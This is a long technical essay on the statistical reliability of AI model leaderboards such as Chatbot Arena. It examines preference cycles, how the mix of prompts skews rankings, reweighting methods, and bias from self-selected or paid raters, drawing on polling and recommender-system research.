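Some of these cycles come from sampling noise, which creates cycles even when the true preferences have none. Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes in which the fitted Bradley–Terry model was exactly true, and the cyclic share averaged 2.5%. Under that model, a share as high as the real one would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The excess remained when Xing required at least 50 or 200 votes per pair, and it was largest for coding prompts.

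Xing estimates that, after allowing for noise, using one score per model loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote. Xing's theory also includes a formula linking this loss to the size of the cyclic part. By that formula, the loss corresponds to a typical error of about 15 rating points for a pair of models, or two percentage points in the win rate of an even match.

The gap between first and fourth place on Arena's text ranking in late November was also 15 points. But a model's score combines its results against many opponents, so the error in its score should be smaller. If the errors were unrelated from one opponent to the next, a model that met ten opponents equally often would have an error of about 15/√10, or 5 points. A different mix of opponents could then reorder the top models but would be unlikely to move a model's score by 50 points. This estimate is rough because it rests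 on 74 of the 496 possible pairs, which the platform had chosen to compare often.

*Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection* (Luo and Liu, 2026) tests whether votes contain more of a common ranking than chance would produce. To simulate chance, the test keeps the size of each result but assigns its direction at random. Luo and Liu applied it to 22,998 older Chatbot Arena votes on 20 models, treating each language separately. Among eight models of the LLaMA family, one shared set of scores explained 79.8% of the variation, against 26.4% expected by chance. The unexplained fifth includes noise and disagreement between languages as well as any intransitivity. When Luo and Liu gave every language the same weight, the explained share fell to 49.0%, which was still more than chance could account for.

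Luo and Liu also found that removing a small share of the votes can change which model ranks first when the leaders are close. Among the English votes, removing 139 carefully chosen ones out of 20,670 moved first place from GPT-4 to Claude Instant.

Language models acting as judges also produce cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) had three of them compare long answers to the same question, and checked whether a judge that preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. GPT-4o failed this check in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3%. In *Close and Sort* (2026), 1,249 (35%) of 3,600 sets of ability-matched judgements by language models contained a majority cycle. Close matches make cycles more likely because small errors are enough to reverse a majority. None of these rates can be used as an estimate for human voters.

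### Is one score good enough?

The best defence of one-score rankings is that they predict votes as well as more flexible models do. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) used about 1.5 million votes between 129 AI models to compare how well several rating systems predicted each next vote. They also tested the Bradley–Terry model statistically and rejected it (p = 0.001). Lower log loss means better predictions, and guessing 50% every time gives a log loss of 0.6931.

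| Rating system | What it estimates | Average prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | One score per model | 0.6607 |
| Elo2k | Several numbers per model, which can represent cycles | 0.6611 |
| Pairwise | A separate win rate for every pair | 0.6619 |

Tang and colleagues explain such results as a trade-off. A flexible rating system can fit cycles, but it has more numbers to estimate and makes larger errors while it learns them. The flexible systems did predict better on data from the card game Hearthstone, so the comparison can detect cycles that matter for prediction. Flexibility didn't help on the AI votes, even with about 23,000 votes per AI model.

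This is good evidence that a single score describes the votes on that platform well. It is weaker evidence that the order would stay the same under a different schedule, because every prediction was for a matchup that the platform had chosen. A rating system could score well on this test while misjudging pairs that seldom meet. Tang and colleagues themselves warn that Elo can fail to recover a consistent order under arbitrary matchmaking, even when the underlying preferences contain no cycles.

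*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) allows a comparison of two schedules, with a language model as the judge. In one, 14 models each face a single fixed opponent, gpt-4-1106-preview. In the other, they all play each other and a Bradley–Terry fit ranks them. GPT-4o wins 51.3% of its matches against the fixed opponent and so ranks above it, but in the full tournament GPT-4o ranks below it, with 1325 points to 1337. Two other pairs of neighbours swap places, and the rest of the order stays the same. When the results are adjusted for answer length, GPT-4o ranks above the fixed opponent under both schedules.

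## How much does a ranking depend on which prompts were used?

The choice of prompts can distort a ranking even when every pair of models meets equally often. If all the models answer the same mix of prompts, the scores are right for that mix but may be wrong for a reader who needs a model for something else. The problem is worse if different pairs of models meet on different mixes, because the fitted scores can then differ widely between two models that are equally good on every kind of prompt.

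### How unequal prompts create a false gap

Suppose that models X and Y are identical. Each beats a third model, Z, on 70% of coding prompts and 40% of writing prompts. X happens to meet Z mostly on coding prompts, which make up 80% of their matches, while only 20% of the matches between Y and Z are about coding. Their win rates against Z are then:

- X: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%
- Y: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%

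If X and Y never meet, the Bradley–Terry fit reproduces both win rates exactly. It places X about 128 rating points above Y and predicts that X would win 68% of their direct votes, when X would actually win half. More votes on the same prompts would only make the gap look more certain. Prompt type is a *confounder* here, meaning it is related to both which models meet and which one wins.

Direct matches between X and Y shrink the false gap but don't remove it. If each of the three pairs has 1,000 votes, and X and Y split theirs evenly, X still leads Y by about 42 points. Weighting the pairs equally doesn't help, because they already count equally and the bias comes from the prompts within each pair. Reweighting the votes within each pair so that coding and writing each count for half removes the gap, because X and Y then both beat Z 55% of the time.

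A false gap can appear only if win rates vary with the type of prompt and the mix of prompts varies between pairs of models, but the mixes don't have to differ by much. With coding shares of 52.5% and 47.5%, X would still lead Y by about 10 points if the two were never compared directly. That is two-thirds of the gap between first and fourth place on Arena in late November.

### When do pairs meet on different prompts?

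Arena's design prevents most of this for the first prompt of a conversation. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the platform as drawing two models at random for each prompt. The user writes the first prompt before seeing any answer, so the models can't influence it. Even if the site draws some models more often than others, each pair gets a random sample of the prompts people are typing at the time.

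Models can still face different mixes of prompts, because the public's prompts change over time and models come and go. The mixes can also differ if a site pools votes from a general leaderboard with votes from a specialised one, such as one for coding, because some models may appear on only one.

Later turns of a conversation are harder to correct for, because users write those prompts after reading the models' earlier answers. A user may ask for a correction after a poor answer or pose a harder question after a good one, so the prompts depend on which two models are answering. Reweighting these prompts to a common mix is risky because it could cancel out a real difference in quality that led users to write them.

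Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, offer an indirect check on how much prompts matter, using 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. They found that votes between related models are more one-sided than Bradley–Terry scores imply. For example, Llama 3 70B beats Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models imply 60.3%. This might be simply because related models were compared on unusual prompts.

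To test that, Bakshi and colleagues reweighted each pair's votes to the prompt mix of unrelated pairs. The log-odds between versions of one model stayed 1.37 times as large as the scores imply, and the multiplier between sizes of one model fell from 1.26 to 1.25. Giving every model a separate score for each week left the two figures at 1.36 and 1.23. Differences in prompt mix therefore seem to have had little effect on this pattern. But the test covers groups of pairs, not ranks, so it can't rule out a false 10-point gap between two particular models.

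### How much do ranks change with the topic?

Random assignment gives all the models the same prompts, but it doesn't make those prompts representative of anyone's needs. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. The researchers sorted the prompts into 400 clusters and then into 53 broader categories. About 30% of the prompts concerned software development or AI.

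When one topic makes up a large share of the prompts, it raises the average score of models that are especially good at that topic. For example, if a model scores 50 points higher on programming than on everything else, and programming makes up 30% of the prompts, its average score is 15 points higher than its score for someone who never asks about programming.

Jung and colleagues also found more than 1,000 prompts that were only greetings, such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner in 79% of them, although the answers were often almost the same. Such votes mostly add noise, and they make up less than 1% of the total. Another 205 prompts asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", a well-known test question.

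Jung and colleagues measured how topic affects rank by comparing the order of models in each category with the overall order. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage. It was 0.76 for simple factual queries, 0.70 for web front-end work, and 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models in the data ranked in the overall top 20, but three ranked in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it won 138 votes and lost 30.

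These shifts are partly noise. The ranking in a category with few votes will correlate imperfectly with the overall ranking even if topic makes no difference. Jung and colleagues smoothed the results from small samples, but they ranked models by win rate, which also depends on the opponents each model faced. However, MiniMax-M1's win rate in mathematics was more than eight standard errors away from its win rate elsewhere, which is much too large a gap to be chance.

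*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) estimates the uncertainty in such changes. It uses the same release of Arena votes, limited to ten widely used models and excluding ties. Each prompt has some of ten tags, such as code or creativity. In the paper's version of the Bradley–Terry model, each AI model has a basic score plus an adjustment for every tag on the prompt. The table shows the estimated ranks of five models on prompts with a single tag, with 95% intervals in brackets.

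| Model | Code | Creativity | Specificity | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (2–7) | 3 (2–9) | 3 (1–8) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 (1–6) | 5 (2–9) | 2 (2–9) | 1 (1–8) |
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 1 (1–2) | 1 (1–1) | 9 (6–10) |
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 4 (2–9) | 10 (6–10) | 2 (1–8) |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 10 (9–10) | 10 (10–10) | 8 (2–10) | 8 (1–10) |

ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 stayed in the top five for all ten tags, so their place there depends little on the mix of prompts. The ranks of Grok-4 and Qwen-Max depend on it heavily. Many of the intervals are too wide to show whether a model's rank changes from tag to tag, but Grok-4's intervals for specificity and problem solving don't overlap.

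Most prompts carry several tags, so Avelar Menendez and colleagues also estimated ranks for combinations of tags. On complex coding tasks with six tags, Grok-4 came last and Qwen-Max second. On creative tasks, Grok-4 came first and Qwen-Max ninth. Both of Grok-4's intervals contained a single rank. This reversal depends on assuming that the adjustments for different tags add up. Grok-4 ranks fifth on prompts tagged only as code, and falls to last when the statistical model adds Grok-4's weak results for problem solving and real-world tasks.

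Prompt length gave a less dramatic result. Avelar Menendez and colleagues compared five models using an older set of about 55,000 votes. On prompts of 14 to 88 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), they could place GPT-4-1106 first, GPT-4-0613 second and Vicuna-7b last. Above about 1,127 tokens, the interval for every model's rank ran from first to fifth, so those votes can't be used to rank the models for someone who mainly submits long documents.

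### Is a single global ranking misleading?

Moondra and colleagues fitted one global Bradley–Terry ranking to 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties on 52 models in 116 languages, then fitted separate rankings to groups of votes that shared a language, a task or both. The top five models in the global ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average in the rankings for separate language families. Grok-4, one of those five, came last in the ranking for the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hausa.

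Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that each is offset by a vote the other way. But if a model wins 64 of 100 votes against a rival, its 36 losses cancel 36 of its wins, so 72 votes cancel even though the model has a clear lead of 100 rating points. They also say that a model with a 50-point lead has only a 53% chance of winning, but on Arena's scale the chance is 57%.

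Their main result is that five rankings together cover more than 96% of the votes, while the global ranking covers 21% at the same threshold. A ranking covers a vote if it gave the actual winner a high enough chance of winning, and a group of rankings covers a vote if any one of them did. This measure rewards disagreement between rankings. For example, a ranking and its exact reverse would together cover every vote at a 50% threshold, whatever the voters preferred.

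Many of the group rankings are also based on few votes. Moondra and colleagues accepted groups with as few as 50 votes, although ranking 52 models requires estimating 51 score differences. Fitting that many differences to so few votes produces extreme scores and confident predictions of those votes, and they tested the rankings on the same votes. Language groups produced a wider spread of scores than random groups, but that is evidence of a language effect only if the random groups were equally small. Rankings by task alone, which mostly use larger groups, predicted votes about as weakly as the global ranking.

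Language may still matter a lot. A fair test would fit the rankings on some of the votes and compare how well they predict the rest. Even then, votes in different languages come from different people, so any effect could come from the voters as much as from the prompts.

Frick and colleagues trained a language model on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to read a prompt and give a Bradley–Terry score for each of 130 AI models on that prompt. On 41,507 votes not used in training, these prompt-specific scores predicted the results much better than the average ranking did. The improvement was several times as large as the average ranking's improvement over random guessing.

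They also built a router that sent each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score. In January 2025 the best version scored 1389 on Arena, compared with 1364 for the strongest single model it could choose. That difference of about 25 points corresponds to a 54% chance of beating the best single model. The average ranking misses real differences between prompts, but using its top model for everything would have been only slightly worse on Arena's own mix of prompts.

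*compar:IA* (2026) describes the French government's platform for comparing language models. It lists the mix of prompts among the influences on the platform's ranking and recommends treating the positions as indicative.

### Standardizing to a stated mix

One repair is to state the target mix and reweight the results to match it. This is called *standardization*. For each topic t, the analyst calculates a model's score on that topic alone, then averages the scores using the chosen weights π(t), which add up to 1:

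standardized score = Σ_t π(t) · score_t

*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) applies this to SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI agents can fix problems in real software. Its 500 tasks are split very unevenly among 12 code repositories. Every agent faces the same tasks, so there is no confounding, but the published score mostly reflects the repositories with the most tasks. Huang gave each repository equal weight instead.

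| Agent | Published success rate | With equal weight per repository |
|---|---|---|
| Live-SWE-agent with Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2% | 76.8% |
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 78.0% |

The order of these two agents reverses, and the largest change across all 134 submissions was 12 percentage points. But each standardized rate has a margin of error of about 7 points, roughly twice what 500 equally weighted tasks would give, because repositories with few tasks now count as much as large ones. With repositories weighted equally, 39 of the 45 pairs in the published top ten had differences too small or too uncertain to name a winner, and no pair had a clear winner after Huang adjusted for testing all 45 at once. The new weights therefore mostly show that these agents are close. On the Open Agent Leaderboard, where Huang weighted benchmarks equally, no score moved by more than 2.7 points and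 the top agent stayed the same.

Huang also calculates how much the weights would have to change to erase a model's lead. In the coding and writing example, X beats Z overall as long as coding makes up more than a third of the prompts. Starting from an even mix, about 17 percentage points of weight would have to move from coding to writing for the two models to tie. A reader who is unsure of the right mix can use this figure to judge whether that uncertainty could change which model leads.

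Standardization requires results for every compared model on every topic that has weight in the target mix, a condition Huang calls common support. In another set of agent tests, Llama had no runs on visual web tasks, and reweighting could not supply the missing results. Leaving out those tasks makes the comparison possible but changes what it measures.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* defines the ranking as an average over prompts and allows the chance of collecting a vote to depend on both the prompt and the pair of models. Recovering that average from pairwise votes requires every pair to have some chance of a vote on every kind of prompt. Votes must also be missing at random once the prompt is taken into account, so the recorded topics must capture every difference in prompts that affects both the matchups and the results. If one pair's "coding" votes come from easy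 questions and another's from hard ones, reweighting by topic doesn't correct for that difference.

Analysts must also decide whether to average point leads or win rates. X's lead over Z is 147 points on coding and −70 on writing, which averages to 38 points. But X's average win rate is 55%, which corresponds to a lead of 35 points. Frick and colleagues use win rates. They predict how often each model would win on the target prompts and fit a new Bradley–Terry ranking to those predictions. *Fisher Random Walk* (2025) extends statistical inference for prompt-dependent scores to cases where the target prompts differ from the ones collected.

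### Borrowing information across topics

Standardization is impractical for narrow topics because they get too few votes. Frick and colleagues note that questions about SQL, a language for querying databases, make up only 0.6% of Arena's prompts. A stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes on such questions, so the site would have to collect between half a million and a million votes in total. Their prompt-reading model avoids the need for so many votes by learning from similar prompts. For large categories such as mathematics, averaging its predictions over 100 to 250 prompts produced a ranking close to the one from real votes.

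Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion*, borrow information in a different way. They arrange the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each topic. Each vote compares two entries in the same column. With other conditions such as language or date, the table gains extra dimensions and becomes a *tensor*. Li and colleagues assume that a small number of underlying skills explain most of the table:

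score of model j on topic t = Σ_k a_jk · b_kt

Here a_jk is how strong model j is in skill k, and b_kt is how much topic t depends on that skill. A table with this structure is called *low-rank*. Nobody has to name the skills, because the method estimates both sets of numbers from the votes. A model with few votes on mathematics can then get a useful mathematics score from its results on other topics that depend on the same skills.

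Separate rankings of 30 models on 10 topics require 290 free numbers, while modelling them with three underlying skills requires 108. The reduction is much larger with more models and topics. Li and colleagues simulated 200 models and 200 topics with 60,000 votes, or about 300 per topic, and the low-rank method had about a tenth of the error of separate Bradley–Terry fits. That test favours the method because they generated the scores from five underlying skills, which is the kind of structure the method assumes.

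They also tried the method on 81,150 Arena votes covering 30 models and 10 topics, the largest of which had about seven times as many votes as the smallest. Three skills accounted for about 95% of the squared size of the scores. When they repeatedly drew a fifth of the votes and estimated how often Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Claude Opus 4 on mathematics, the estimates scattered by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for separate fits. That is equivalent to having about 37% more votes. The comparison treats separate fits to all the votes as the truth, although those fits are also somewhat noisy.

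The low-rank method requires every combination of topic and pair of models to have some chance of appearing. Its version of inverse probability weighting also requires those chances to be known or easy to estimate. Li and colleagues show that they are easy to estimate if the topic doesn't depend on which models are drawn. This is true of first prompts on Arena at any given time, but not of the example of X, Y and Z, where the topic depended on the pair. In that case, an analyst would have to estimate a separate topic mix for each pair.

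The assumption about shared skills can also hide a model's unusual strength in one subject, which is the kind of difference a reader is looking for. The theory requires that no single model or topic dominate any of the underlying skills. A model like MiniMax-M1, which is unusually strong in mathematics, may not fit this pattern. If that strength doesn't follow from its other results, the method will tend to pull its mathematics score down towards what those results predict.

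## What follows when raters choose themselves?

People decide whether to visit a site for comparing AI models, what to ask there, and whether to vote after reading the answers. How these choices affect a ranking depends on whether people make them before or after seeing the answers.

People decide to visit and write their first prompt before they see any answers. Arena then draws the models at random, so at any given time every pair is judged by the same mix of people on the same mix of questions. A ranking based on enthusiasts' votes can therefore reflect their preferences accurately but still be wrong for everyone else. *RSI Arena* (2026), for example, collected its votes over four days at an AI conference in San Francisco and online, so its visitors probably know more about language models than most users do. The mix of voters can also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're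 Getting Pickier* describes Arena's voters as a "large and changing public". Models that are on the site at different times are then judged by different voters, which can create a false gap between them, as a changing mix of prompts can.

People decide whether to vote after reading the answers, so their decision can depend on which answer they prefer. Drawing the models at random does not prevent the resulting bias.

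### When supporters of one model vote more often

Suppose 2,000 people compare models A and B, and 1,000 prefer each. If 60% of those who prefer A vote and 40% of those who prefer B do, A receives 600 votes and B 400. These odds of 1.5 give A a lead of about 70 rating points over an equally good model. The 1,000 uncast votes are missing not at random. With two million people instead of 2,000, the margin of error would shrink from 22 points to 0.7, but the false lead would still be about 70.

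More generally, let v_i be the chance that someone who prefers model i's answer goes on to vote. Then

recorded odds that i beats j = true odds × v_i / v_j

If v_i is the same against every opponent and the Bradley–Terry model is true, the fit gives model i a score of s_i + ln v_i instead of s_i. The recorded votes still follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so tests of that formula, such as summing the log-odds around loops of models, can't detect the bias.

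Small differences in voting rates matter. If 51% of model A's supporters vote and 49% of model B's do, A gains 7 points, which was the gap between first and second place on Arena's text ranking in late November.

It is hard to guess which models benefit when raters choose themselves. People who get a complete answer may leave satisfied, so a good model would lose votes, while people who get a bad one may vote against it or close the page. Arena gives everyone some reason to vote by revealing the models' names only afterwards. People with no preference can choose "tie" or "both are bad", and in RSI Arena's first round these two buttons accounted for 22% of the 1,291 votes that passed its checks. No published data seem to show how many Arena visitors leave without voting or which answers they preferred.

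A few people may visit to promote one model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of Arena, cites experiments in which voters identified which model had written an answer and voted accordingly. Arena tries to prevent this with bot detection and limits on votes per internet address, but these measures don't correct for honest visitors who are more likely to vote when they prefer one model.

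### How a million votes can be worth forty

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of a self-selected sample. Take a target population of N people, n of whom vote. For each person, let R be 1 if they vote and 0 if they don't, and let G be 1 if they prefer A and 0 if they prefer B. The error is the share of voters who prefer A minus the share of the whole population who do, and it equals the covariance of R and G divided by n/N. Writing the covariance as a correlation times two standard deviations gives

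error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between voting and preferring A, and σ is the standard deviation of G, which is 0.5 when opinion is evenly split. In the example, half of the 2,000 people vote, so the square root is 1. The correlation is 0.2, so the error is 0.2 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.10, which turns a true 50% into a measured 60%.

Now suppose a million people vote out of a billion users, opinion is evenly split, and the correlation is only 0.005:

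- error: 0.005 × √999 × 0.5 ≈ 0.079, so A appears to win 57.9% of the time
- false lead: about 55 rating points
- margin of error calculated from a million votes: ±0.7 points

A random sample of only about 40 people would estimate this share about as accurately as the million votes do, with a typical error of 0.079. Meng's own example is the 2016 US presidential election. With a correlation of about −0.005 between answering a survey and supporting Donald Trump, 2.3 million self-selected answers would estimate his support about as accurately as 400 random ones.

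Other surveys show the same pattern. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) reports that a non-random survey in India in 2021 typically had about 25,000 respondents, yet it estimated vaccine uptake less accurately than a designed survey of about 2,700. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found that a 2024 US election poll missed Trump's vote share by more than ten standard errors in some of the states with the largest samples, including California and Texas. In states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming, the errors stayed within the normal margins.

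With a million votes, even the correlation of 0.005 means that A's supporters are about 1.4 times as likely to vote as B's. The correlation also depends on what share of the population votes. If A's supporters stay 1.5 times as likely to vote as B's, the error stays at 10 percentage points, but the correlation falls from 0.2 when half the population votes to about 0.006 when one person in a thousand does. A correlation measured in an election poll therefore can't simply be applied to an AI leaderboard. *Big data, big problems* (2021) makes a similar point about vaccine surveys, where a rise in the correlation need not mean that the bias has grown. It also objects that the formula leaves out every source of error except sampling. On a leaderboard, for example, some votes come from people who did not read both answers.

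Nobody can estimate the correlation from the votes alone, because everyone in the data voted. Pollsters can calculate it after an election, once the official count is known, but AI leaderboards have no such count.

### Songs people chose to rate

Researchers who study recommender systems, which suggest songs, films or products, have measured this kind of bias directly. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2007) compares ratings that listeners of Yahoo's LaunchCast internet radio chose to give with ratings of randomly assigned songs. In 2006, each listener was asked to rate ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000. The main analysis covers 5,400 listeners who had also rated at least ten songs from that set during normal use.

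The randomly assigned songs received far fewer four- and five-star ratings than the songs listeners had chosen to rate. When a listener had rated the same song both ways, the two ratings generally agreed, so a change of mind doesn't seem to explain the difference. When asked, 65% of listeners said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

Marlin and colleagues used 400 of the listeners to estimate the chance that a rating of each value appeared in the normal data. The table shows these estimates beside the survey answers, with "hate" matched to one star and "love" to five.

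| Opinion of the song | Chance that the normal data contain the rating | Listeners who said they rate such songs "very often" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 star (hate) | 1.4% | 78% |
| 2 stars (don't like) | 1.1% | 64% |
| 3 stars (neutral) | 2.7% | 37% |
| 4 stars (like) | 6.3% | 73% |
| 5 stars (love) | 22.5% | 94% |

A five-star rating was 16 times as likely to appear as a one-star rating, although most listeners said they often rated songs they hated. This is probably partly because listeners could steer the station towards music they liked, so they seldom heard songs they hated. Arena's visitors can't do this, because the site chooses the models and hides their names. The 16-fold difference is therefore a poor guide to the size of any bias in votes on AI models, but the survey answers show that strong opinions make people more likely to give a rating.

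Self-selected data can also lead researchers to choose the wrong method. Marlin and Zemel (2009), in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, trained several methods on ratings that listeners had chosen to give. A simple method that assumed ratings were missing at random predicted other self-chosen ratings better than two methods that modelled why ratings were missing. Those two methods did better on randomly assigned songs, so researchers who tested only on self-chosen ratings would have picked the method that was worse at predicting ratings for songs in general.

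### Weighting by the chance of a rating

*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) corrects for this selection with inverse probability weighting, which weights each rating by one divided by its *propensity*, the chance of observing it. Using the radio estimates, a one-star rating would get a weight of about 71 and a five-star rating a weight of about 4.4.

Schnabel and colleagues tested the weighting on a complete table of simulated film ratings. They revealed about 5% of the ratings, mostly high ones, and then judged two sets of predictions. One set wrongly gave five stars to some one-star films, and the other gave five stars to the same number of four-star films.

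| Films wrongly predicted as five-star | True average error | Unweighted estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-star films | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Four-star films | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The unweighted ratings put the two sets in the wrong order, because they contained few one-star films and so hid the worst mistakes.

On the Yahoo data, weighting nearly halved the average squared error on randomly assigned songs, from 1.89 to 0.99. In a second test, 290 paid workers rated coats they had looked at in a mock online shop, along with others chosen at random. The improvement in that test was about 9%.

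This correction requires every rating to have some chance of being observed, and the analyst must know that chance or model it well. If the true chance is P and the analyst assumes P̂, each rating gets an average weight of P/P̂ instead of 1. In the voting example, suppose the analyst knows only that half of the people voted. Weighting every vote by 1/0.5 gives A 1,200 votes and B 800, so A still has 60%. Weighting A's votes by 1/0.6 and B's by 1/0.4 gives each model 1,000, but choosing those weights requires knowing how the non-voters would have voted.

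Schnabel and colleagues found that even rough estimates of the propensities never did worse than no weighting in their simulations. But the simulations were favourable because their propensity model matched the way ratings had gone missing, and they estimated the propensities using a small random sample of ratings. For the Yahoo songs, they likewise used 5% of the randomly assigned ratings. A random sample was also important for Marlin and colleagues, whose method improved its predictions much less when it had to learn the propensities mainly from self-chosen ratings than when they fixed the propensities using the 400 listeners. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, describes how to evaluate propensities for self-selected ratings as still an open problem.

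Votes on AI models only partly meet these conditions. A platform knows the chance of drawing each pair because it sets that chance itself. If it keeps the conversations that end without a vote, it can also estimate how voting depends on things it records, such as the prompt, the language, the length of the answers and the models. But it can't tell whether people who preferred B were less likely to vote than otherwise similar people who preferred A. To find out, it would need votes from a random sample of visitors, most of whom would have to agree to vote. The chance that a person visits at all is even harder to estimate, and it is zero for people who never use such sites, so weighting the votes can't make them represent those people.

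### Matching raters to a population

When researchers know who their raters are, they can standardize the results to a population of people, just as they can to a mix of topics. They weight each rater by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Suppose a model wins 60% of votes from people under 35 and 45% from everyone else. If 80% of the voters are under 35, the model wins 57% of votes overall. If only 30% of the target population is under 35, the model's true win rate is 49.5%, so it actually loses slightly more often than it wins. This method is inverse probability weighting with one propensity per group, so it works only if voters and non-voters in the same group have the same preferences.

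HUMAINE, a large study of AI models, weights its raters in this way. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe it in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They paid 23,404 participants in the UK and US £9 an hour to compare 28 models. They recruited from 22 overlapping groups, or *strata*, defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation in each country, and collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons per stratum. A Hispanic Democrat under 35 could take part up to three times, once for each group.

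Participants chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three rounds. They then judged the models on four qualities and picked an overall winner or a tie. Payment for completing the task gave them a reason to vote whichever answer they preferred, which should reduce the bias from people leaving without voting.

Petrova and colleagues analysed the results with a Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. Each AI model has a baseline score plus adjustments for a rater's age, ethnicity and politics, and the ranking averages these adjustments using census shares:

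population score = baseline + c × (Σ w_age · u_age + Σ w_eth · u_eth + Σ w_pol · u_pol)

The w's are each group's share of the population, the u's are the model's adjustments for that group, and c is a constant that keeps the three combined adjustments on the same scale as a single one. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. DeepSeek-V3 (the March 2025 version) came second, and Magistral Medium, Grok 4 and Grok 3 followed closely, with overlapping intervals.

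Rankings varied most by age. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium ranked first in the US and second in the UK among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among this older group in both countries. A site whose raters are mostly young could therefore rank Magistral Medium well above where the whole population would.

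Some of this movement is noise. Each model averaged only about 130 to 190 comparisons per stratum. By the rule of thumb for Arena's margins, a stratum's votes alone would give a margin of error of at least ±50 points. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so small changes in score could move them several places. But noise is unlikely to explain why the shift for age was about twice as large as for politics or ethnicity. Political and ethnic groups were no larger than age groups, so noise should have moved their rankings about as much.

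It is less clear that age itself changed people's judgements. Participants chose their own topics, so older people may have preferred different models because they asked about different things. In HUMAINE, health was the most common subject, at 12.9%, and technology accounted for 8.1%. On Arena, software development and AI accounted for about 30%. The categories aren't identical, but recruiting different people evidently brings in different questions.

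The weighting also assumes that the separate effects of age, ethnicity and politics can be added together. Petrova and colleagues checked this assumption using the share of comparisons that ended in a tie. Adding the separate effects left 7% of the variation in tie rates between groups unexplained for age and politics in the US, but 50% for politics and ethnicity in the UK. Some of the unexplained variation in the UK may be noise, because the smallest combination there had only 26 observations.

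Which population a survey is weighted to match can matter more than how the weighting is done. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) found that several ways of weighting a survey to match AI users gave similar results. Weighting it to match the general population instead lowered the share of people whose main assistant was ChatGPT from 58% to 52% and raised Gemini's share from 25% to 31%. HUMAINE's census weights also represent the general population, including people who rarely use AI. A ranking can also represent groups that disagree without averaging them into one population.

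### Paid raters are self-selected too

HUMAINE recruited its participants through Prolific, a company that runs a panel of people who sign up for paid studies. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which has an interest in showing that volunteer votes are unrepresentative. Their weighting balances age, ethnicity and politics but can't correct for other differences between people who join such a panel and people who don't.

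*Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) shows how large those differences can be. The study recruited 331 German citizens through Prolific to test a chatbot about elections, and limited how many came from each combination of sex and education. Even so, 88% of them had used Wahl-O-Mat, a popular website that matches voters with parties, compared with an estimated 37% of eligible voters. Their median age was 30, and about half used an AI chatbot at least weekly. A study of AI models could similarly recruit too many people who are interested in technology, which census weights don't account for. The raters who provide training data for reward models are also usually recruited and paid, so they aren't a random sample either.

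### The case for volunteers

An important advantage of volunteers is that many bring questions they actually want answered. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave this as a reason for letting visitors write their own prompts, since a fixed set of questions can't cover the variety of real use. Even *The Leaderboard Illusion* accepts that such sites collect real-world prompts and feedback at scale. Someone who needs working code has a reason to notice when it fails, whereas a paid participant may invent a task just to complete the study. Programmers choosing a coding assistant could reasonably trust Arena's voters more than a sample that matches the census.

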